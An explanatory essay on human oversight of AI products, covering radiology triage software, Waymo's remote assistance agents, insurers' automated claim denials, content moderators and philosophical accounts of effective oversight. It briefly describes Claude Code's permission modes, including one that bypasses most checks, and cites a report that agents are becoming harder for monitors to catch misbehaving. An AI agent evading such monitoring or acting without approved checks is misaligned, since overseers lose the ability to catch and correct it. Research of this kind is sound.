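# Human oversight of AI products: who the overseers are and whether product designers are accountable

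## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), usually called keeping "a human in the loop", means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a doctor who rereads a scan that software has already read, the driver of a car that steers itself, and an office worker who clicks "approve" before a software assistant sends an email. *Humans in the Loop*, a law-review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), cites more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. The Social Science Research Council describes such provisions as a significant new trend in US bills, one that has continued into 2026. The phrase "a human in the loop" covers several quite different arrangements, some of which do very little to protect people.

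### One scan and the people around it

Aidoc's BriefCase software analyses CT scans of the head from emergency departments for bleeding inside the skull. If it suspects a bleed, it sends a notification with the patient's name to a radiologist's desktop, so that the radiologist can open the urgent scan first. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the product for flagging suspected bleeds. Clinicians still make the diagnosis and, according to a summary of the regulator's file by Innolitics, remain responsible for viewing the full images when they receive an alert. The radiologist reads the scan, agrees or disagrees with the flag and writes a report. The treating doctor acts on the report, and the patient goes to surgery or goes home, perhaps without knowing that software was involved. In January 2026, the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the FDA had cleared an expanded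 version with 11 new indications.

The product designers behind that pop-up are the product managers, interface designers and engineers who decided what the software looks for, what the notification shows and what the radiologist can change. Aidoc is the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The hospital that buys and uses the software is the deployer. The radiologist is both a user of the system and its first overseer, since nobody else sees both the flag and the scan before the report goes out.

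*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, describes four more overseers in its worked example, a brain-bleed detector. Unlike the first overseer, they are not there when the patient is. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a slow change in how well the AI performs. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. A clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the vendor.

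### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Several people and organisations often share this work, as they do in the hospital. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening can mean correcting a single report, halting a process, escalating the case or having the system retrained. Overseers can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the power to change it.

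Under the last part of the definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. A radiologist who accepts every flag does not meet this standard, despite being present. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of success. At the lowest, the human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, error detection, the human notices a bad output and decides whether to override it. At the highest, synergy, the human rejects the AI's errors and trusts it when it is right, well enough that the pair outperforms either one alone.

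Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone who is involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, whether or not that person can do any good. They deliberately include people who can't, because the laws they study regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do their job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has the same worry. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) added that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how an organisation designs it, and that riskier uses need more formal and more robust processes.

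Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to appoint overseers and train them. Yet the makers of chatbots tell ordinary users to check important answers, and AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) prompt their users to approve actions along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that this blurs the line between user and overseer. These users don't fit the definition, because nobody has appointed or trained them. But often nobody else is watching, so it makes sense to call them overseers too, and to ask how well anyone has equipped them for the role.

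### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to interrupt them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in AI-assisted recruiting, gives civilian examples of all three: a recruiter who works through candidates with an algorithm's help is in the loop, the supervisor of an industrial robot is on the loop, and collision detection systems leave people out of the loop. Leaving people out can be reasonable, because humans sometimes lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to help.

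According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person in the loop to approve each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping under a heavy workload. Having people on the loop, where they monitor the system, keeps it fast but relies on vigilance, which declines over time. The book adds a position "over the loop", where people set objectives and review aggregate performance. This scales well, but people are late to notice harm to an individual. Despite these drawbacks, the trend is towards less frequent approval. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), participants agreed almost unanimously that in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to on the loop as confidence grows. One participant, discussing the energy industry, anticipated how firms might "incrementally release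 the human".

A single product can change category in a second or two. Claude Code is an AI agent from the company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's documentation, as it stood in November 2026, describes several permission modes:

- In Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows the user a permission prompt. The user is in the loop.
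- In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. A user who keeps an eye on the screen is on the loop.
- A bypass mode drops nearly all the checks. A user who starts it and goes to lunch is out of the loop.

A user can switch a Claude Code session from Manual to auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab a few times. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still described a default in which every file write and shell command needed approval, but by November auto was the built-in starting mode for ordinary terminal sessions in current versions. A company that deploys the tool can switch auto mode off for all its programmers. The provider therefore sets the initial level of human approval, and the deployer and the user can change it.

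Some arrangements fit two categories. In what Anthropic calls Plan Mode, the agent presents its plan, the user edits and approves it, and the agent then carries out the steps while the user can still interrupt. That user is in the loop for the strategy and can be on the loop for each step. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator as an example. Passengers are in the loop if the task includes choosing a floor, but not if it is only moving the car up and down, which human operators once did.

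### Where the phrase comes from

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because of its history. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three separate traditions, each with its own idea of what the human is there to do.

In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents unintended harm, like the pilot who watches an autopilot. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to motors. When that circuit extends to a person at a console, as it does in aviation and in the control of remote machinery, the person is literally in the loop.

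The debate over autonomous weapons gave the human a different task, authorising grave actions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. It also put some weapons with a nominal supervisor in the last group, "out of the loop", on the ground that the supervision was too limited to matter. Civilian offices have the same problem. In 2017, police in Durham, England, deployed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the score. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision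 is in effect automated.

In machine learning, the third tradition, people label data and correct a model's outputs so that the model improves. Wilson and colleagues accept that this too is a real loop, but it is designed for learning, not oversight. A company could therefore say truthfully that it keeps humans in the loop because people label its training data, while no one checks what the finished product tells a patient or a job applicant. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it puts a system in the best possible light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts. They want people to stop using the loop metaphor for deployed decision systems altogether. The criticism is fair, since a rejected job application does not go back round a loop, but we still need to ask whether the machine waits for a person before it acts.

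All three traditions apply when a user answers an AI agent's permission prompt. The user is guarding against accidents and authorising an action, and the answer may later help train the next model.

### Nine jobs for one human

A person's position in a process does not explain why the person is there. Crootof and colleagues found that policymakers rarely give the reason, and listed nine possible reasons, which they call illustrative rather than complete.

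| Job | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, fit general advice to the individual case, counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because this patient refuses them |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot pulls a plane out of an autopilot's nosedive |
| Justification | Give reasons for a decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
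| Dignity | Treat the affected person as a person | A human judge passes sentence |
| Accountability | Be the one who answers or takes the blame | A doctor keeps the final say over a program's advice |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | A reviewer's signature ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A person must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in the cab of an automated truck |
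| Interface | Help the public deal with the system | A tax adviser types a client's answers into a program |

Most people expect a human in the loop to correct the system's mistakes, and a case from Michigan shows why. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged those who did not reply with fraud, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of the findings made this way were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect, but even the reviewed cases had an error rate that would be unacceptable in a court.

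The other jobs have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached its answer, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there to bear legal liability only needs to be present. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a clerk at the Department of Motor Vehicles. The clerk may be a good interface between the public and the system, but when a customer's record is plainly wrong, the clerk can only reply, "that's all the computer will let me do." More training would not help, because the software gives the clerk no way to correct the error.

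One purpose of keeping a human in the loop can also hide another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have good reason to argue that they catch mistakes, and sometimes they do. But a better algorithm might catch mistakes more cheaply, and that option goes undiscussed when nobody admits that preserving jobs is part of the aim. Two other purposes, dignity and legitimacy, are even harder to define. EU rules give users of online platforms a review by qualified staff after an automated decision about their content. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, argues that it remains unclear whether the mere presence of a human brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

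### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often confuse responsibility, accountability and liability when discussing a failure. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Someone is accountable if they have to explain their conduct to another party who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear another legal penalty. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the human in the loop responsible if that person had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, but institutions often blame people who had none of these.

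In the Boeing 737 MAX case, moral responsibility, accountability and liability did not all fall on the same parties. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, was ordinary automation, and it could push the nose down when the pilots did not expect it. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in MCAS. They also found that Boeing and particular employees had knowingly misled the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, about the system, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. The employees who knew and kept quiet bear the most moral responsibility, and pilots who lacked the information bear hardly any. The regulator was held accountable along with Boeing, as a congressional inquiry into the plane's design and certification faulted both. The corporation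 was held liable, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to defraud.

A person's liability for the same mistake can also depend on what an AI system found and what jurors know about its errors. Medicine@Brown (2025) reported an experiment in which researchers at Brown University asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist fared worse when an AI system had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, jurors sided with the patient half of the time, or a third of the time if they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

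## Who are the human overseers?

The radiologist who checks the output of a brain-bleed detector has years of training and signs the report that other doctors act on. Other AI products rely on office workers who answer queries sent by driverless taxis, insurance doctors who sign denials, job-centre clerks, contractors who sift social media posts, and customers who have to check the output themselves. These people differ in who employs them, what they see, how long they have for each case, what they can change and what they risk by objecting.

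### The people behind a driverless taxi

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, develops and runs its driverless taxi system, so it is both provider and deployer. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a remote assistance agent in an operations centre. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and can propose a lane or a path, as Futurism reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026). According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents give advice on request, which the software can use or reject, and they do not drive the cars or watch over a particular set of them.

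Much of the detail about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. He published their replies together, starting with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora. In Waymo's letter, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explained how a request works:

1. The software sends a question to a pool of agents and gets one whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way to or from a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad.
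2. The agent looks at the scene and replies, usually within seconds. The car's software stays in control throughout, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.
3. If advice does arrive, the software checks it against current conditions and follows, delays or ignores it. The agent goes back to the pool and may next hear from a car in another city.

The agents are closer to consultants than to supervisors. They answer questions from the cars, which range from whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to how to get around an obstacle. They have no brake pedal, unlike the test driver in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They also see a car only when it sends them a question, so they can't spot a problem that the car hasn't detected.

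About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through vendor companies. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and Waymo trains them in US road rules. A senior Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, handles the more complex jobs. Its members respond to collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing. They also have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

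Some of the work has little to do with driving. When passengers fall asleep, an agent tries to wake them through the car's speakers, looks at them through the interior camera and calls 911 if they do not stir. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to The Straits Times' *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic emergency service calls*. Only about 3 percent ended with a trip to hospital. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

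### How many cars per agent?

Waymo has refused to disclose its ratio of agents to vehicles, but on 17 February 2026 it said it had about 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents on duty, which is roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Nobody watches the vehicles continuously, and some are parked at any given moment, so this does not mean that each agent watches 43 of them.

The number of rides is a better guide to the agents' workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week, or 34 per agent-hour. If the agents never paused, they could spend an average of 106 seconds on each ride. That is plenty of time if most rides need no help, but it would be far too little if many needed help at once.

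In San Francisco, many cars did need help at once on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. City officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

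More agents might not have been enough, because some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult when remote assistance handles each car separately. Waymo has since changed its software and set up a system for prioritising problems. California now requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as ABC7 News reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

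The fleet has also grown, to roughly 4,000 cars in October according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. If 70 agents were still on duty, there would be about 57 cars for each agent. To keep February's ratio with 20,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 agents on duty at a time. The company expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how often the cars send requests for help.

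### What seven companies would not tell a senator

The main finding of *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, was that none of the seven companies would disclose how often their remote workers step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests reveals little because the software resolves most of them itself. That argument is reasonable, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which would have met the objection. *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, published by etn.se, reported that Markey was working on a bill to force companies to disclose such data.

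The companies were more forthcoming about working conditions, though some left gaps:

| Company | Where agents work | Hours | Can they drive the car? | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | No | An inquiry, which may lead to changes in tools or procedures |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | No | Simulation training and counselling; dismissal if serious problems persist |
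| Motional | Nevada | Not given | No | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | About 7.5 hours of active work | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Removal from duty for coaching |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | About 9-hour shifts | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Instant decertification, then retraining |
| Zoox | United States | Not given | No | Feedback from supervisors |

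Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas, and the only one where a large share of agents lack a US driving licence. Markey's office considers both a safety risk. Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026) reports a different concern from Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, that workers abroad would see live video of Washington's streets. Waymo replied that the car can refuse any guidance it assesses as unsafe, but this does not address who sees the video. California's new rules require remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence. Regulators had also proposed a dedicated permit for them, but the final version requires one only for people who drive cars remotely, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

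Agents can generally stop work when they are tired. At Waymo they log out and the system gives their tasks to someone else, and Tesla does not make agents continue if they report fatigue. However, only Aurora described a policy against retaliation for reporting safety concerns. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification as soon as they make a mistake. This gives them good reason to be careful, but also to answer quickly, even when a question needs more time.

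### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally while it was stopped.

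The car had been right to stop, and the human agent made things worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his office cited this incident as a reason to doubt them. The office also asked whether the agent had a US licence. But the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff cannot explain the error.

The companies' examples suggest why the safeguard did not help. Waymo described a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and Motional described one that would not drive into an object. In both cases the car's sensors can detect the hazard. In Austin the software requested help because it could not reliably interpret the signals on the bus, so it was less able to reject a wrong answer.

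The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of self-driving cars, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Agents' mistakes are unlikely to be the only cause, since Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix their software. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether that fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

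### Doctors who sign denials

Doctors who review claims for health insurers have much more formal power than a robotaxi agent, because their signature can decide whether the insurer pays, but some have even less time. In 2023 ProPublica described PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. Software compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it, and set the mismatches aside. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

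Cigna answered that the system speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, and that nobody loses care because the review comes after the treatment. Patients could still have to pay for the test themselves. The doctors had the authority to approve any claim, but the process gave them no reason to look at one. PxDx matched codes, which did not require sophisticated AI, but the doctors would have been in the same position if it had.

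In 2024 ProPublica reported on Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who reviewed cases prepared by nurses. Day said that she took longer because she checked the nurses' work for errors, and that her managers, who tracked doctors' speed, threatened to fire her for being too slow. Cigna denied that it valued speed over accuracy.

A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, runs a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how many days an elderly patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at the subsidiary told case managers to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that those who strayed risked discipline or dismissal. If the report is accurate, the case managers could see the patient's circumstances and disagree with the tool, but their employer counted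 disagreement as poor performance.

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the tool was wrong more than 90 percent of the time. They based that figure on how often patients won their appeals, which is weak evidence about the tool's overall accuracy because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. UnitedHealth maintains that the tool is only a guide and that doctors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families proceed with their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The ruling did not settle how much those doctors relied on the tool.

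Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make the decision and must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The requirement to consider the individual patient matters most, because doctors had already signed Cigna's denials. The act sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still give its doctors too many cases to consider any of them properly.

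### Recruiters and caseworkers

Recruiters usually work for the company that is hiring, or for an agency. Hiring software gives them a ranked list of candidates, often with a score for each. They can normally invite anyone on the list, but they tend to start at the top. If the software hides low-scoring applicants, the recruiter may never see its worst mistakes. Recruiters also have little time. In 2018 the job site Ladders tracked recruiters' eye movements and found that they spent an average of 7.4 seconds on their first look at a CV. It was a small commercial study, but the figure is plausible. Recruiters who distrust the ranking can read further down the list, but filling the vacancy then takes longer.

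Welfare caseworkers should make good overseers, since they are public employees and often meet the person the software has assessed, but they may rarely overrule it. In 2014 Poland began using a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on an interview at the job centre, and the category determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to Jędrzej Niklas, who described the system for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The system was a simple questionnaire with a scoring rule, so the difficulty of understanding machine learning does not explain the clerks' reluctance.

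The categories may often have been right, so the low number does not prove that the clerks missed many errors. But clerks had to explain themselves to a supervisor only when they disagreed with the computer.

### Outsourced content reviewers

Social media companies use software to detect posts that may break their rules, and pay people to judge many of the posts that the software or users flag. These people often work for a contractor. In 2022 TIME magazine investigated the Nairobi office of Sama, which moderated content for Facebook. Some workers there took home as little as $1.50 an hour. They watched videos of murder and rape, and had a target of about 50 seconds for each item.

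A reviewer in this position can remove a post, leave it up or pass it to someone more senior, but cannot change the rules or the software that fills the queue. Quality checkers recheck a sample of decisions, so a reviewer who departs from official policy on principle gets a lower score. Objecting as a group was riskier. According to TIME, Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had led colleagues in a 2019 campaign for better pay and conditions.

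These workers, like Waymo's agents in the Philippines, work through vendors, far from the engineers who build the product. Their conditions are otherwise quite different. A Waymo agent can take a break between requests and sees mostly traffic.

### Customers

Consumers oversee AI products without being hired to do so. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, require chatbot users to evaluate the accuracy of an answer before they use or share it. Tesla owners can buy a feature called Full Self-Driving, which still needs constant human supervision, as Markey's office noted.

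In some ways chatbot users have more freedom than any employee. They can take as long as they like, ignore an answer, and complain without fear of losing their job. But they often lack the knowledge to judge what they are told. Someone who asks about a drug interaction probably does not know the answer, and sees only a confidently worded paragraph. To check it properly, they would have to do the research they hoped to avoid. Drivers, by contrast, know how to drive but may have only a second or two to react. Users who approve a coding agent's actions can be in either position, depending on how well they understand the code.

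Customers also have very little influence over the product. They can press a thumbs-down button or cancel their subscription, but unlike a hospital's clinical lead, they cannot suspend the system for everyone else.

### Do the people closest to the output have the least power?

Robotaxi agents and content reviewers fit this description well. They see individual cases, handle each one in a minute or less, and have no say over the system that produces them. People with more authority, such as the hospital governance committee in Gaube and colleagues' example, see summaries and samples long after the events.

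But overseers with more authority do not always have more time. Cigna's doctors had full authority over each claim but almost no time to review it. Chatbot users have plenty of time, but they have no authority over the answers other people get. Waymo's Event Response Team is also an exception, because its members deal directly with crashes and are the most senior agents.

Senior clinicians are the clearest counterexample. The radiologist with the brain-bleed detector can overrule the software without asking anyone, and a professional licence and scarce skills make it easier to stand up to an employer. But radiologists are also short of time. In 2015, researchers at the Mayo Clinic calculated that a radiologist there had to interpret an image every three or four seconds to keep up with the workload.

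An overseer's seniority therefore matters less than whether the employer treats careful review as part of the job or as a delay. Cigna's reviewers were doctors too, but Cigna had built a process that let them sign fifty denials in the time it takes to read one patient's name and history. We can't tell from these examples how common such arrangements are, because journalists and senators investigate places where they suspect a problem, and a doctor who reads every file is unlikely to be reported on.

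## What does an overseer need in order to make a difference?

Overseers need more than authority, which Cigna's doctors had, or time, which chatbot users have. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues tried to work out everything an overseer needs. They come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, and they start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm and the person knows about that action, can carry it out and wants to.

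### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues define an overseer as effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make enough of a difference to the relevant part of the world, by changing either the system or only its effects. A factory worker might see a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hit the stop button, which does nothing because its cable has come loose. She is alert, understands the danger and wants to prevent it, but she can't. Sterz and colleagues call a button like this a pseudo-option. A working button that would halt the whole production line is a real option, though an unattractive one. The power an overseer needs depends on the product. Someone who oversees a tool for scoring university applications, for example, may only need the power to disregard a score and report the problem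 to the provider.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision one faces, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. Suppose a loan officer can overturn any decision by a credit model but sees only a score of 37 out of 100. She can't tell when to use her authority. An explanation of the score might help, but so might the applicant's file, because she needs to recognise mistakes, which may not require understanding the model.

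Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The Waymo agent in Austin could see live video from the car, so the agent probably overlooked the school bus's signals or misread them. For overseers of AI agents, even getting the information may become harder. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

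Overseers have self-control if they can choose any of the courses of action open to them and follow through. This covers more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The screens show everything, the controls work and the watcher wants to do well, but cannot keep paying attention. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect. People who stop paying attention soon lose track of what is happening, so self-control is rarely the only thing missing for long. Overseers can act quickly and still have self-control, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before an injury, which Sterz and colleagues count as self-controlled.

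Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role. Overseers should want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, so a worker who kept stopping the production line just to be safe would not qualify. A claims reviewer who approves outputs she suspects are wrong because she gets a bonus for speed would not qualify either, even if she is alert, understands the files and can reverse the software's decisions. A more conscientious reviewer might give up the bonus, but Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the incentives that undermine oversight.

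Bad intentions can also lead to too many overrides. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A manager who looked only at the number of overrides might think this person was unusually diligent.

Many features of a job affect several conditions at once. If overseers have only a few seconds, they may not learn enough to decide, and if the override button disappears after a split second, they also lose their causal power. Requiring people to explain their decisions can make them more attentive. But if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork, and Polish job-centre clerks had a similar incentive.

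Sterz and colleagues accept that all of this is a matter of degree. They call an overseer effective if the overseer is effective enough for the context, and they leave open how much is enough.

### Is effectiveness just responsibility plus good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." They define a morally responsible person as one who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to the outcome, so the formula follows from their definitions.

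It is still useful because it separates two kinds of failure. The worker whose stop button doesn't work and the reviewer who approves bad outputs for a bonus are both ineffective, but the worker isn't responsible for the injury, while the reviewer is fully responsible for the bad approvals.

The definition of responsibility is open to challenge, though. Imagine a radiologist who stays at a party all night and arrives at work exhausted. She sincerely tries to catch the software's mistakes, but she can't concentrate and misses a brain bleed. Most people would hold her responsible because she chose to stay out, and her intentions on duty are fitting. According to the formula, she should be an effective overseer, but she isn't. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she is responsible for coming to work exhausted but not for missing the bleed. This would save the formula, but it is a narrow view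 of responsibility, since we usually blame drunk drivers for the crash as well as for the drinking.

Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge a smaller problem. If hitting a stop button by reflex is not really a decision, an overseer could be effective without being responsible, and the formula would need an exception.

In practice, it is hard to decide whether an overseer's knowledge is "sufficient". An inspector can test a stop button more easily than they can test whether a reviewer knows enough to spot mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a trade-off in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in many different settings. Professional qualifications don't prove that an overseer knows enough. An experiment described in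 *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that even physicians may have difficulty detecting an AI system's malfunctions.

### When control leads back to the designer

The exhausted radiologist is responsible because of something she did earlier, but sometimes the earlier mistake was someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a philosophical account of control that covers both situations. They were responding to the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many people called for "meaningful human control" but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. The two philosophers argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and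 tracing, which they also apply to self-driving cars.

Tracking means that a system, including the people who operate it, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter to them. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. A good record doesn't prove that a system is tracking the right things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

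The relevant reasons can be society's rather than the operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic rules as society understands them, even if its owner interprets them more loosely. The reasons can also be bad. In the philosophers' view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it. By the same logic, a company that deliberately uses a hiring tool to exclude women can also have such control over the tool.

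Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose a vendor's engineers know that their hiring tool often misreads foreign qualifications, but assume that recruiters will deal with it. The recruiters accept that the final decision is theirs, but think the tool is more accurate than it is. Nobody meets the tracing condition, and the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

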